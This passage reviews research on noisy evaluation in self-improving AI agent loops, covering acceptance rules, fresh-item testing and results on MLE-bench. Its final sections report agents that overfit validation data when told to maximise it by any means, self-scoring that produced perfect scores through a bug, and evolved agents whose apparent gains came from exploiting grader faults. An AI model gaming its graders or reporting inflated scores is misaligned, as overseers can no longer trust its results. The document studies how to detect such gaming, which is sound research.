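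Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*, in which new versions have to beat a current score inflated by past luck. Their data are consistent with it. With 16 items, the measured gain from changes accepted in the first round exceeded the true gain by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly as the model predicts. For changes accepted later, against a version chosen on the same items, the excess was 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the model predicts for fresh items. The study doesn't isolate the cause, since later candidates also inherit some of the current version's luck.

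Lock-in isn't necessarily bad, because most later proposals make the instruction worse. Only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction. In one small comparison on TREC, with 64 items and three runs per method, drawing new items every round doubled the number of accepted changes but lowered the final gain from 21.3 points to 14.4. This version also produced fewer valid rewrites per round, which may explain part of the difference.

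### Stricter rules for accepting a change

To guard against noise, Hu and Tang tested three ways of requiring more evidence before accepting a change. The first shrinks the measured gain, using an average and spread from a separate pilot run, and accepts the change only if the shrunken gain is positive. The second chooses a winner on half the items and confirms it on the other half. The third is a McNemar test, which uses only the items that exactly one of the two versions gets right.

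For single decisions on fresh items, stricter rules helped. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the shrinkage rule raised it by 0.28. It did so mainly by accepting changes 8% of the time instead of 44%.

Over whole runs, none of the rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 items, the shrinkage rule ended 2.1 points below it and the split test 1.6 points below, and chance could explain either difference. The McNemar test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected nearly every change. Lock-in may partly explain these results, because if greedy acceptance already has a hidden threshold, a second one mostly blocks real improvements.

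In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) judged strict testing more favourably. The PACE rule treats each comparison as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version gets an item right, and halves it whenever only the old version does. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. A change with no real benefit has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however long the test runs. Eight straight wins are enough, but a single loss raises the number of wins needed to ten.

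In ZayxShawn's main experiment, the agent's instructions contained a planted flaw, and removing it produced a very large gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no improvement on new questions. PACE made only the one useful change. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained an average of 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference isn't reliable. When the planted flaw was milder, worth about 18 points, greedy acceptance gained 18 and PACE 14.

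The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A strict test can easily detect one huge improvement, but much of the gain on TREC came in smaller steps, which 16 items can't confirm. PACE's guarantee also covers only a fixed candidate tested on fresh items, so it doesn't hold if the agent first picks the best of four or reuses items that shaped earlier choices. ZayxShawn did find that greedy acceptance was harmful when no improvement was available. It made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw losses like this in exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones.

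A safeguard that needs less compute is to repeat only the doubtful measurements. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system of research agents, accepts a large improvement at once. If the gain is within two standard deviations of run-to-run noise, it reruns the program with a new random seed and requires both runs to beat the current best. This catches gains that come from luck in training, but not those that come from a lucky choice of validation items if both runs use the same ones.

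Acceptance rules can't help much when the candidates barely differ. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) scored 100 written skills for agents on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. With one attempt per task, choosing the higher score picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance, and language models acting as judges did no better. Some skills were useful, but picking the best of the 100 for each task overstated their benefit. Measured success rose from 49.2% to 61.8%, and only 3.4 points of that rise exceeded what would be expected if all the skills were equally good.

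### Testing again on fresh items

Testing on fresh items can't undo a bad choice, but it can measure how much the agent has really gained. Hu and Tang compared ways of estimating a loop's total gain after 19 rounds of selection with 16 items. The table covers 151 runs, whose true gain averaged 6.2 points. The last column gives the root-mean-square error.

| Estimate | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
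|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Own score with shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Only the first and latest instructions need scoring, so 64 fresh items take 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop uses on its candidates. The resulting estimate of the gain is right on average, but its typical error is almost as large as the typical gain, and confirming a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items. Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations and removes most of the average error, but partly because overestimates and underestimates cancel. For greedy loops, its average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points depending on the task and model, because it can't correct for luck that all the candidates in a round share.

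If the agent sees its score on the fresh items and then makes more changes, those items become part of the selection set and are no longer fresh. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which searches for more efficient agent harnesses, permanently rejects any candidate that fails the held-out test and never feeds the result back into the search.

### Research agents on MLE-bench

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much noisy selection hurts performance in a more realistic setting. Their agents worked on 22 competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark drawn from Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Each agent had 24 hours to write and revise programs, which it scored by cross-validation on the training data. It then submitted the program with the best validation score. The best agent in the main experiments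 earned a medal in 47.7% of attempts.

Choosing the final program by its test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. So the agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted.

In another experiment, agents used test scores throughout the search. For tree search and evolutionary search, this was no better than using them only for the final choice. For greedy search, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the gap. Noise during the search seems to have mattered less than noise in the final choice, which suggests spending extra evaluations on a shortlist at the end.

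The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better selection could recover, because picking the highest test score also introduces selection bias. The same bias affects the remedy that Toledo and colleagues examine, which is to submit the three programs with the best validation scores and count the one with the highest test score. This improved results by about 10%.

### Luck, faulty measurement and gaming

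A gap between validation and test scores, which Toledo and colleagues call overfitting, can have several causes. In selection by luck, the agent keeps a program because chance errors raised its validation score. In gaming, a change raises the score by exploiting how the evaluation works. Bugs in the scoring code can look like either.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, stopped agents from scoring their own programs. Earlier agents had chosen their own validation splits and reported their own scores. In one case, a bug in an agent's evaluation code produced perfect scores on any data. The new system fixes the splits in advance, hides the labels and scores every program in a separate container. After 72 hours, its agents ranked at the 76th percentile of human competitors on average, compared with the 56th when they scored themselves. Selecting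 programs by test score would have raised the average by about four more percentile points.

Choosing the final program on data that the search had never used made almost no further difference. The researchers conclude that evaluation noise, such as lucky splits, caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not overfitted to the validation data. The claim about overfitting is well supported, but the claim about noise is less certain because the new system removed lucky splits, scoring bugs and opportunities for gaming all at once.

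*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) separates luck from gaming more clearly. The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight datasets, mostly with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. When the agents saw only validation scores, those scores stayed close to results on held-out data, even over several hundred experiments. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. Many agents trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one.

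The size of the validation sets probably explains much of the good results in the first experiment. In a variant, agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of yes-or-no answers can lead to the final model. A standard bound over all these sequences limits the error in the final model's score to 4.7 percentage points with 5,000 validation examples, but to only 83 points with 16.

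To detect gaming, Bertran and colleagues had a fresh agent rebuild each model from the training data and a description of at most 128 tokens. That is long enough to describe a sound strategy but too short to hold memorised validation examples. The rebuilt models fell short at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at six of the other 64.

Testing on fresh items reveals gains that came from luck or memorised examples, but not those that came from a fault in the grader, because the same grader marks the new items. Zeng and colleagues found such faults behind many of the largest published gains from self-improving agents. For each gain, they looked for the single-sentence instruction most responsible and added only that to the original agent. This recovered a median of 90% of the improvement. The instruction was often to use the one answer format that the grader accepted. When they repaired the graders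 and restored the official tests, the median gain of the evolved agents fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.
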